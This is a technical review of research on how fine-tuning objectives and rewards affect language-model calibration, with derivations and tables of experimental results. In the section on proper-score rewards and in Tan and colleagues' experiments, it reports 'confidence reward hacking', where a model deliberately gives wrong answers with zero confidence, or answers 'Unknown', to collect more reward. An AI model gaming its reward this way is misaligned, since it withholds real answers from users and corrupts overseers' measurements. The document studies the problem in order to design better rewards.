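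Xie and colleagues used β = 0.05, which makes the exponent 20. A 60% majority then multiplies the ratio by about 3,300, and an 80% majority multiplies it by about a trillion. DPO's loss is a cross-entropy, so it is proper, but the probability it estimates is the share of people who prefer a response. It doesn't train the model to write that response with the same probability.

The loss has no minimum when everyone prefers the same response, because a larger *h* always lowers it. With β = 0.05, multiplying the ratio by 22,000 lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.47, and the push towards a higher ratio is still about three quarters as strong as at the start. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that when everyone prefers the same response, the optimal probability of the rejected one is zero,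 however large β is.

Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer a response, there is a 51% chance that three people will all choose it, and a single comparison is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. But how much this helps depends on β. A reward difference of 3 multiplies the ratio by about 20 when β = 1 and by about 10 trillion when β = 0.1.

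Their alternative, IPO, replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that has a finite target. For a unanimous preference, the target multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by e^{1/(2β)}. At β = 0.1 this factor is 148, which moves a pair of equally likely responses to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for a model that almost entirely disregards minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response to another and a perfect reward model scores it slightly higher, maximising the reward without a penalty makes the model give that response every time.

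The KL penalty prevents this but introduces a bias from the reference model. With β = 1 and two responses, the trained model's preference for the first is

$$\frac{q_0\,s}{q_0\,s + (1-q_0)(1-s)}$$

where *q*₀ is now the reference model's preference for it. This equals the human share *s* only if *q*₀ = 0.5. If the reference model prefers the first response by 99 to 1 and only 30% of people agree, the trained model still prefers it with a probability of 0.98. Collapse is the extreme case in which *q*₀ is 0 or 1 and human preferences make no difference. When the authors sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's preference was usually close to 0 or 1. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible.

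Xiao, Hou and colleagues use the term more broadly in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), for any case where the model's preference for a response exceeds the share of people who prefer it. Under the DPO formula, this happens to every majority preference when β is below 1 and the two responses start out equally likely. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority becomes a 98% model preference. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is correct.

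This would explain overconfidence on tests that preference tuning never covered, but the spread is a hypothesis about how models generalise, and the mathematics doesn't imply it. Both papers also compare the model with people's preferences, which may differ from what is correct.

Reward models can also reward confident wording directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two copies of existing responses, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 attached and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, even for responses that people had rejected. This bias shifts the optimum towards high verbalised confidence regardless of accuracy. The flaw here is in the learned reward, so a better reward model would fix it.

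### Rewards that are proper scores

Calibration at the optimum depends on the objective, not on whether training uses SFT or reinforcement learning, the contrast that Xie and colleagues draw. Reinforcement learning can use a proper reward, and supervised training can use an improper loss, such as the 1 − *p* loss from Li and colleagues.

Suppose the model writes an answer and then a confidence *q*, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

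$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is highest at *q* = *p*. With a log score, the expected reward is the negative of the cross-entropy, so it is also highest at *q* = *p*. In both cases the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. Unlike the "Yes" or "No" reward, these rewards depend on the stated number, so overstating it lowers the expected reward.

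A proper score alone can fully reward a wrong answer. If a model reports its actual probability *p* of being right, its expected Brier reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. The model could therefore give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* fixes this by adding 1 for a right answer. The expected reward becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

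Adding 1 isn't enough for the log score, because the log penalty has no upper limit. The table compares the expected rewards when the model's best answer has an even chance of being right:

| Reward | Best answer, confidence 0.5 | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brier only | −0.25 | 0 |
| Log only | −0.69 | 0 |
| Right or wrong plus Brier | 0.25 | 0 |
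| Right or wrong plus log | −0.19 | 0 |

With the last reward, a deliberate mistake pays better whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards avoid it. They connect these rewards to the tests proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer at a threshold *t*. A grader can score one answer at every threshold, counting it as an abstention wherever *t* is above the stated confidence *c*. Averaging the points with a weight of 2(1 − *t*) gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Other weights give other proper rewards.

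These rewards have the same optimum but penalize errors in stated confidence differently, which matters if training stops before reaching that optimum. With equal weight at every threshold and *p* = 0.8, stating 0.95 lowers expected reward by 0.127, while stating 0.65 lowers it by 0.038. With the Brier version, either error lowers it by 0.0225.

A reward given only for right answers doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues class it as weakly proper, because an honest confidence gets the same reward as any other. It provides no incentive to state confidence honestly, but it also doesn't push the stated number towards 0 or 1 the way the reward for "Yes" or "No" does.

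### How GRPO can undo a proper reward

A proper reward must also be paired with an algorithm that optimizes it without bias. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used the log score as the reward to train models to state the probability of uncertain events, such as the outcomes of gene experiments. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of predictions, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. They show that the division biases the updates but the subtraction does not.

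Their approximate formula for the bias leads to a simple result when the sampled predictions cluster around *q* with a small spread *s*. If the event happens, raising a prediction improves the log score at a rate of 1/*q*, and the rewards in the group have a standard deviation of about *s*/*q*. If it doesn't happen, raising the prediction worsens the score at a rate of 1/(1 − *q*), and the standard deviation is about *s*/(1 − *q*). After the division, both rates have the same size, 1/*s*. The average push on the prediction is therefore

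$$\frac{p - (1-p)}{s} = \frac{2p-1}{s}$$

The numerator is the slope of the right-or-wrong reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the extra penalty for confident mistakes that made the log score proper. The same calculation gives the same result for the Brier score. Predictions should therefore rise to the maximum when *p* is above 0.5 and fall to the minimum when it is below. Bereket and Leskovec observed this with GRPO. PPO and a version of GRPO without the division gave calibrated predictions. The training runs in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also used GRPO without the division.

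Xie and colleagues treat PPO and GRPO as one family that causes overconfidence. That grouping fits when the reward is 1 or 0, but not when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

### How far training goes, and which probabilities it changes

Even when certainty is the optimum, training may not reach it. With a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty, the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of "Yes" is (2*p* − 1)*q*(1 − *q*), which shrinks as *q* approaches 1. At *p* = 0.6 and a step size of 1, a model that starts at 0.5 needs about 66 updates to reach 0.9 and about 540 to reach 0.99. At *p* = 0.51, it needs ten times as many. Under plain gradient ascent, the remaining distance to 1 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, whereas Xie and colleagues describe probability growing exponentially through repeated updates.

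GRPO's division speeds this up. With large groups, the model reaches 0.99 in about 100 updates instead of 540. But Xie and colleagues sampled only eight outputs per prompt, and at *q* = 0.99 all eight will be "Yes" 92% of the time. The rewards are then identical, so the prompt provides no reward signal. Developers may also stop early. Xiao and colleagues (2024) say this can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the target itself is biased.

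The theory predicts even less about measures of confidence that the reward doesn't include. Under the Brier reward, the best model writes "0.7" with a probability of 1 when its answers are right 70% of the time. The token probability is as sharp as it can be, and the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. A reward for right answers likewise doesn't include the probability of "Yes" to a later question about the answer. That probability may change because the same weights produce both, but the formulas don't predict the direction. The reward affects semantic confidence more directly, since this measure adds up the answer probabilities that the reward sharpens.

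A very high answer probability also doesn't prove that the reward caused it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* took a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, had it write out its reasoning, and then measured the average probability of the answer's tokens. On questions that require combining several documents, this measure had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, so it still ranked answers fairly well. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The paper attributes the inflated probabilities to the model committing to an answer while it reasons, which could happen in a model trained by any method.

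## Experiments that train the same model with different objectives

Researchers can isolate the effect of an objective by training copies of one model with different objectives and measuring each copy's confidence in the same way. Xie and colleagues ran such a test to support their claim about SFT.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B

Xie and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba whose last training stage was already GRPO. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of seven benchmark settings. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, AG News asks for the topic of a news article, and CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of common sense. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, appears twice, with and without supporting documents. They measured label confidence on the four tasks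 with fixed options and self-evaluation confidence on the other three.

Each copy trained for 1,600 steps. For SFT, the targets were the benchmarks' own labels or, in mathematics and trivia, correct answers that the model had written itself. (Imitating GSM8K's original solutions cut the model's accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%.) The self-evaluation targets were "Yes" for right answers and "No" for wrong ones. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward for answers and judgements alike. DPO used the SFT targets as the preferred responses. These are the averages over the seven settings:

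| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT also gave the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC in all seven settings. Its ECE ranged from 0.013 on BoolQ to 0.066 on TriviaQA with documents.

The results on TriviaQA without documents show what kind of errors lie behind these averages. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. The table gives average confidence and accuracy for seven of the groups, starting from the least confident:

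| Group | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 17% right | 0.12, 5% right | 0.00, 14% right | 0.00, 14% right |
| 3 | 0.23, 24% | 0.23, 15% | 0.00, 17% | 0.00, 18% |
| 4 | 0.98, 34% | 0.31, 23% | 0.00, 30% | 0.00, 27% |
| 5 | 1.00, 45% | 0.46, 44% | 0.01, 44% | 0.29, 42% |
| 6 | 1.00, 59% | 0.64, 64% | 0.96, 67% | 1.00, 62% |
| 8 | 1.00, 82% | 0.86, 91% | 1.00, 89% | 1.00, 87% |
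| 10 | 1.00, 94% | 0.94, 98% | 1.00, 96% | 1.00, 88% |

Before training, confidence jumped from 0.23 to 0.98 between the third and fourth groups, although accuracy rose only from 24% to 34%. After GRPO, the jump came between the fifth and sixth groups, where accuracy passes 50%, which is where a right-or-wrong reward should put it. The GRPO model is therefore overconfident about its stronger answers and underconfident about its weaker ones. For example, its confidence in the fourth group is zero, although 30% of those answers are right.

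Xie and colleagues explain the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO by the rise in accuracy. This explanation fits tasks like BoolQ, where almost every confidence is close to 1 and the ECE is therefore close to the error rate. It doesn't fit TriviaQA without documents, where GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and DPO lowered it by 0.9, yet the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO. About 70% of GRPO's improvement came from the fourth and fifth groups, where confidence had dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The model's confidence was still close to either 0 or 1 after GRPO, but the cutoff between the two was better placed.

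The SFT model makes the opposite mistake on this task. Its confidence is too high in the low-confidence groups and too low in the high-confidence groups, so its probabilities aren't spread out enough. Judging from the ten group averages, dividing the logits by a temperature of about 0.75 would lower the ECE from 0.05 to about 0.02. A simple adjustment could therefore still improve the model after 1,600 steps, so it was not quite locally loss-optimal on the test questions.

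Xie and colleagues also tested whether the better confidence estimates were useful. They let each model answer a trivia question from memory first, and looked up documents only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31% for the original model, and from 2% to 84% for the SFT model. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model used lookups for 58% of questions and gained 18.75 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 19.75 if it always used them. When the two models used lookups about equally often, however, their accuracy gains were similar. The original model gained 7.9 points from lookups on 21.5% of questions, and the SFT model gained 8.3 points from lookups on 19.4%. So the main benefit of SFT here was that the threshold could be used to control how often the model looked things up.

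### Differences besides the objective

The large drop in ECE after SFT is good evidence for a narrow version of the claim. Xie and colleagues applied a proper loss to the same probabilities they later measured, using labels that recorded whether each answer was correct. The labels came from the training portions of the benchmarks used for testing. At 32 examples per step, SFT made about one and a half passes over the data. The maximum-likelihood argument should work well under these conditions. The experiment didn't test ordinary SFT on written demonstrations, which contain no wrong answers labelled "No".

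GRPO and DPO both lowered the average ECE relative to the starting model. GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged, while DPO made it worse. The abstract says that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". Both did much worse than SFT, but that doesn't show that they degraded the starting model. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so it may have had little calibration left to lose. Applying GRPO to the calibrated SFT model would have tested directly whether reinforcement learning undoes calibration, but the paper reports no such run.

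DPO also had a weaker training signal. It trained on 16 pairs per step for less than three quarters of a pass over the data, at half the learning rate of SFT. The rejected response was a random wrong label in tasks with fixed options and an empty string in mathematics and trivia. A model can learn to prefer any answer to an empty string without learning which answers are right. Developers normally train DPO on pairs of plausible responses, so these results may not apply to ordinary preference tuning.

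There is also no comparison with temperature scaling. In the original model, the six most confident groups on TriviaQA all have an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, but their accuracy rises steadily from 45% to 94%. Confidence differences too small to appear in the table therefore still tracked accuracy, so simple post-processing might have removed much of the ECE without changing the weights. Temperature scaling could not have produced SFT's increase in AUROC on this task, from 0.829 to 0.908, because it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence.

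All the training runs used one model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. Xie and colleagues also measured four other models without training them, and one, GLM-4-9B, was already well calibrated on some tasks. Its ECE was 0.016 on HellaSwag, 0.025 on CommonsenseQA and 0.037 on BoolQ, compared with 0.182, 0.196 and 0.149 for Qwen3-4B before training. But GLM-4-9B's self-evaluation was poor, with an ECE of 0.315 on TriviaQA without documents. In a similar experiment on GLM-4-9B, SFT would have had little room to improve label confidence but a lot of room to improve self-evaluation.

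### Supervised fine-tuning after preference tuning

Xiao and colleagues, whose 2025 paper blames overconfidence on preference collapse, tested a similar repair on four models and compared it with temperature scaling. They used DPO-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 2 and Mistral, along with Vicuna-7B, which they describe as trained with RLHF. Vicuna's developers, however, describe it as Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning, and if that is right, preference tuning can't explain its miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were badly calibrated, and left out the official Llama 3.1 because its calibration was already decent. The results therefore show how well the repair works on badly calibrated models, but provide little evidence about how common such models are.

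The training set had 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: MMLU (many academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The researchers made five passes over these questions with a small set of added weights, applying cross-entropy only to the letter of the right answer. They then measured label confidence on 2,000 new questions from the same benchmarks and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training.

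They compared the result with two alternatives. For temperature scaling, they chose the temperature that minimised ECE on a validation set. Label smoothing is also supervised training, but its target gives the right option slightly less than the full probability and divides the rest among the other options. Each cell shows the ECE on the training benchmarks, followed by the ECE on ARC-Challenge:

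| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.190, 0.101 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.122, 0.082 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.101, 0.050 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.187, 0.112 | 0.065, 0.042 |

On the training benchmarks, SFT had the lowest ECE for all four models, although the gap to temperature scaling was small for Olmo 2 and Mistral. On ARC-Challenge, SFT was clearly better for those two models, while temperature scaling was slightly better for Llama and Vicuna. SFT also raised accuracy in every case, which temperature scaling can't do because it never changes which option has the highest probability.

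These figures cover only the option that the model rates most likely. Xiao and colleagues also report classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all the options. By that measure, temperature scaling beat SFT on the training benchmarks for every model. Olmo 2's classwise ECE was 0.087 before training, 0.080 after SFT and 0.036 with temperature scaling. A developer who needs the probability of the second-best option would therefore draw a different conclusion from this experiment than one who needs only the confidence of the top answer.

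Label smoothing's poor result is hard to reconcile with the maximum-likelihood argument. Its loss is still cross-entropy, and with a small amount of smoothing, the probabilities that minimize the loss differ only slightly from the true frequencies. By that argument, it should have improved calibration nearly as much as ordinary SFT, but for Llama it lowered the ECE only from 0.195 to 0.190. Either the amount of smoothing or some other detail of the training mattered more than using a proper loss.

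Fine-tuning on 3,000 questions could also have undone the gains from preference tuning. To check, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between each model's responses from before and after this fine-tuning. It chose the later responses in 46% to 62% of comparisons, so there was no sign of a general decline in quality.

### Pushing accuracy further

Xiao and colleagues also tried to raise accuracy further by applying cross-entropy to the text of the questions as well as the answers. This made the models less well calibrated, even with an added penalty for calibration error:

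| Average over the four models | Before | SFT on answers | SFT on questions and answers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training benchmarks | 57.8% | 60.0% | 77.9% |
| ECE, training benchmarks | 0.174 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 68.1% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| ECE, ARC-Challenge | 0.118 | 0.042 | 0.075 |

Without the penalty, accuracy on the training benchmarks reached about 90%, but calibration was poor. With only the penalty and no cross-entropy, the model guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and an ECE close to zero.

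They explain the pattern with two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy that a model with an ECE of zero can reach. Below this threshold is the calibratable regime, where a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it is the non-calibratable regime, where by definition no model has an ECE of zero. They also prove that at any accuracy, some model has a classwise ECE no greater than twice the distance to the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, some model with 70% accuracy has a classwise ECE of at most 0.2. On their account, preference-tuned models usually start below the threshold, and the extra training raises their accuracy above it.

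This theory has a serious weakness because its definition of the threshold doesn't rule out a simple recalibration. If a model gets 83% of questions right, someone could keep all its answers and report a confidence of 0.83 for each one, like the base-rate predictor, which would bring the ECE for its top answers to zero. If developers can recalibrate even the most accurate model this way, no model lies above the threshold and the non-calibratable regime is empty. The regime can exist only if something prevents this adjustment, but the proofs of the bounds assume a model that can represent any distribution. Such a model could answer every question correctly with full confidence, which would put the threshold at 100%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real network.

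The ARC-Challenge results suggest overfitting instead. Training on the question text raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points on the three training benchmarks but not on ARC-Challenge, where calibration still worsened, with the ECE rising from 0.042 to 0.075. Overfitting may also have weakened the penalty, which pulls confidence towards the accuracy observed on the training questions. A model that has memorised some of those questions is more accurate on them than it would be in use.

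### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* measured confidence at several points while a model worked through mathematics problems, whereas the models in the previous two studies answered directly or judged a finished answer. Li and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems. For SFT, the targets were a larger teacher model's solutions, limited to those with correct final answers. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions, and the teacher supplied target probabilities for each token.

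The study's confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is by averaging the negative log-probabilities of the model's top few candidates. With two candidates, the score is 0.69 if each has probability 0.5, and 2.31 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, because the unlikely candidate has a large negative log-probability. The score isn't the probability of any event and can exceed 1, so the study reports how useful it is for ranking problems and solutions rather than its expected calibration error (ECE).

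A different objective performed best at each stage. The table first shows the AUROC, before reasoning, for predicting whether the model's most common answer would be right, averaged over four benchmarks. It then shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, using all tokens and using 30% of them by cutting off solutions whose confidence had dropped. The last two columns compare a majority vote among all finished solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%, also averaged over the four benchmarks.

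| Model | AUROC before reasoning | AIME 2024, all tokens and 30% | Majority vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.594 | – | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8%, 26.9% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 21.6%, 22.9% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8%, 26.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation gives the best signal before reasoning, SFT during it and GRPO after it. The first conclusion needs qualifying because the GRPO model's AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, far below chance. The model tended to be more confident on the problems it later failed, so reversing the order of its scores would give an AUROC of 0.680, better than on-policy distillation. However, a user would need problems with known answers to discover that the scores should be reversed. The benchmarks are also small, with 30 problems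 in each year's AIME.

During reasoning, SFT's advantage was largest in the gain from early stopping. SFT and on-policy distillation had almost the same final accuracy on the 2024 AIME. On MATH500, a broader set of problems, on-policy distillation reached 79.2% with 30% of the tokens, compared with 73.2% for SFT. The clearest result came after reasoning, when keeping only the most confident solutions raised the GRPO model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and lowered that of the SFT and distillation models by about 5 points each.

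The authors traced these differences to how confidence changes over the course of a solution. In the SFT model, correct solutions had somewhat higher confidence than incorrect ones most of the way through. In the GRPO model, correct and incorrect solutions had almost the same confidence at the start, but their confidence diverged once the model had committed to an approach. In the distillation model, incorrect solutions came to have higher confidence than correct ones in the later part. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each GRPO solution and taking a vote among the most confident 5% of solutions raised average accuracy to 63.5%, 6.1 points above the majority vote. The authors chose the last 40% using results from the 2024 AIME, which is also one of the four test sets, so the figure may be slightly too high.

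These findings concern ranking, so they don't contradict the low ECE that Xie and colleagues found. But they show that SFT doesn't reliably improve confidence in every sense. SFT improved ranking in the Qwen3-4B experiment, where the targets marked which of the model's answers were wrong. When the targets were correct solutions only, ranking before reasoning got worse, and choosing the highest-scoring finished solutions was a poor way to find the right answer. The information in the labels may explain these results better than the choice of SFT, although the two studies also used different confidence scores.

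### Reinforcement learning with proper scores

In all the reinforcement learning runs described so far, the reward depended only on whether an answer or judgement was right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compared that reward with one that also includes the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. The experiment started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with no SFT beforehand and no KL penalty. The main training set contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with several irrelevant ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

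They also trained a separate 7B model to predict whether the answers of the model with the right-or-wrong reward were correct, using cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels. This is close to the self-evaluation training that Xie and colleagues used, except that a second model does the judging. The last column gives the average ECE on six datasets outside the training set, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

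| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, with cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the ECE equalled the error rate, 0.37, and the AUROC was no better than chance. A model that states a confidence near 100% for almost every answer produces this result. The ECE was still lower than the base model's because accuracy had risen so much, as on BoolQ in the Qwen3-4B experiment. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and so did not offset the overconfidence, and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

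Adding the Brier score reduced the ECE to 0.03, slightly lower than the supervised classifier's, with almost no loss of accuracy. In mathematics, where training used 15,000 problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised training was better in every comparison, which fits the theoretical point that the scoring rule matters more than the training method. Calibration also improved outside the training set, but the average ECE there was still 0.21, high enough to mislead anyone who took the stated confidence literally.

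The Brier model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Removing the analysis raised the model's ECE only to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

One version of the mathematics model had a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning, on 500 solutions with written analyses of uncertainty but no confidence scores. This lowered the ECE from 0.10 to 0.08 on mathematics and from 0.25 to 0.18 on other subjects. But accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it had known.

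Bereket and Leskovec tested proper rewards on events that are uncertain even to someone who knows all the relevant facts. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen frequency of "yes", and trained a very simple model to state the probability of "yes". With the log score as the reward, training with PPO gave an ECE of 0.005, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation gave 0.002. Standard GRPO gave 0.239 and pushed the stated probability for every category to 0.01 or 0.99.

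They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real experiments. The test set contained only genes that the model hadn't seen in training. The ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO, 0.036 without the division and 0.038 with PPO. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration. Standard GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early in training, but they evaluated it at the same late step as the other methods to see where it would settle. Stopping sooner might have made it less overconfident.

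These runs by Bereket and Leskovec used the same KL coefficient (0.001) as the GRPO run of Xie and colleagues, and a model of the same size and family. So a weak KL penalty is compatible with good calibration when the reward is a proper score and the algorithm doesn't distort it. The comparison is limited, though, because Bereket and Leskovec measured the confidence the model wrote as a number, while Xie and colleagues measured the probability of a token. None of these studies used a proper reward in reinforcement learning and then checked whether the token probabilities were calibrated too.

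Tan and colleagues tested whether confidence reward hacking, in which a model gives wrong answers on purpose, happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with more than a dozen rewards. One test used a version of HotpotQA similar to the one above. Easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one and hard questions keep neither. Accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

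| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong plus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped trying to answer. Doubling the Brier term makes the expected reward for an honest answer *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the chance of being right. This is negative when *p* is below 0.5, so on hard questions the model gets more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, compared with training on the right-or-wrong reward. In some runs the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

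The incentive didn't always have this effect. On BigMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term hardly changed accuracy, even though the model solved only about a third of the hardest problems. On DeepMath, a more difficult collection, the same reward reduced accuracy almost to zero. Reducing the weight of the log term to about 0.19 prevented the collapse on every dataset. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when a model will learn the trick.

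They also checked whether average stated confidence was above or below accuracy. Among the rewards that the model can't increase by making deliberate mistakes, the right-or-wrong reward generally left the model most overconfident, and adding the ordinary Brier score left it well calibrated on BigMath. Two other models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, showed similar trends, except that Qwen3-4B often failed to follow the required format on DeepMath, which distorted its results. Since the right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, the overconfidence may have been present before training and gone uncorrected.

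## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data and the length of training

Xie and colleagues got a well-calibrated model from about one and a half passes over labelled data. Other researchers used the same loss on similar data and got models that are nearly certain of every answer. The differences seem to depend on which examples the model is trained on, how many labels each example has, and how long training lasts.

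### Why repeated passes push towards certainty

In the 70/30 example, the upward pushes from the A examples and the downward pushes from the B examples balanced at a probability of 0.7. But if the model can tell an example apart from all the others, that example has only one label, so there are no downward pushes to balance the upward ones. The push on the target token shrinks as its probability rises, but it reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Starting from 0.5 with a step size of 1, ten updates raise the target's probability to 0.91, and a hundred raise it to 0.99. A second pass over the data repeats the same labels, so it raises the probability further without adding information about how often each label is right.

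This certainty about memorised examples can carry over to new questions, because the same weights produce both sets of answers. The model's confidence on new questions can keep rising after its accuracy has stopped improving, and a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice the problem.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the calibration error on new data into the calibration error on the training data and the gap between the two. In their experiments, deep networks were typically calibrated on their training data, and the calibration gap was no larger than the generalization gap, which is the difference between the error rates on new and training data. By this rule, a network that gets 99% of its training examples and 70% of new ones right could have a calibration error of up to about 0.29 on new data. If it got only 72% of the training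 examples right, the limit would be about 0.02. More data and smaller models narrow the generalization gap, so they should also improve calibration.

Carrell and colleagues' rule is an observed pattern, but *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves a related result for yes-or-no classifiers. If a broad family of statistical tests gives similar results for a classifier's behaviour on training data and new data, the classifier's calibration error is similar on both. A classifier that has memorised its training labels does not meet this condition.

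### Learning a known distribution

With natural questions, nobody knows the true probability of each label. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by naming a distribution and its parameters in each prompt and asking for one number drawn from it. Calibration here means that the model's numbers match the stated distribution, so no single answer is right or wrong.

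The study fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters in two ways. The hard-target method drew a number from the prompt's distribution and trained the model on it with ordinary cross-entropy. It used each of 1,988 prompts 32 times, with a fresh draw each time. The soft-target method trained the model on the correct probability of every possible next token. For example, suppose a distribution gives 0.2 to "10", 0.3 to "12" and 0.5 to "20", and each digit is a token. The first digit is then "1" or "2" with equal probability. After a "1", the next digit is "0" with probability 0.4 and "2" with probability 0.6.

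They tested on 12 held-out families of distributions, including one with four separate peaks that resembled no training family. For each prompt, they drew 1,000 numbers, sorted them, and measured how far they were from the values expected under the target distribution. Training on single draws and training on exact probabilities both reduced this error by a median factor of two to four. With the same number of updates, the results of the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

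Changing the sampling temperature couldn't produce the same result as fine-tuning. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both fine-tuned versions in only one case, the smallest Qwen3. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the shape of the distributions as well as their spread.

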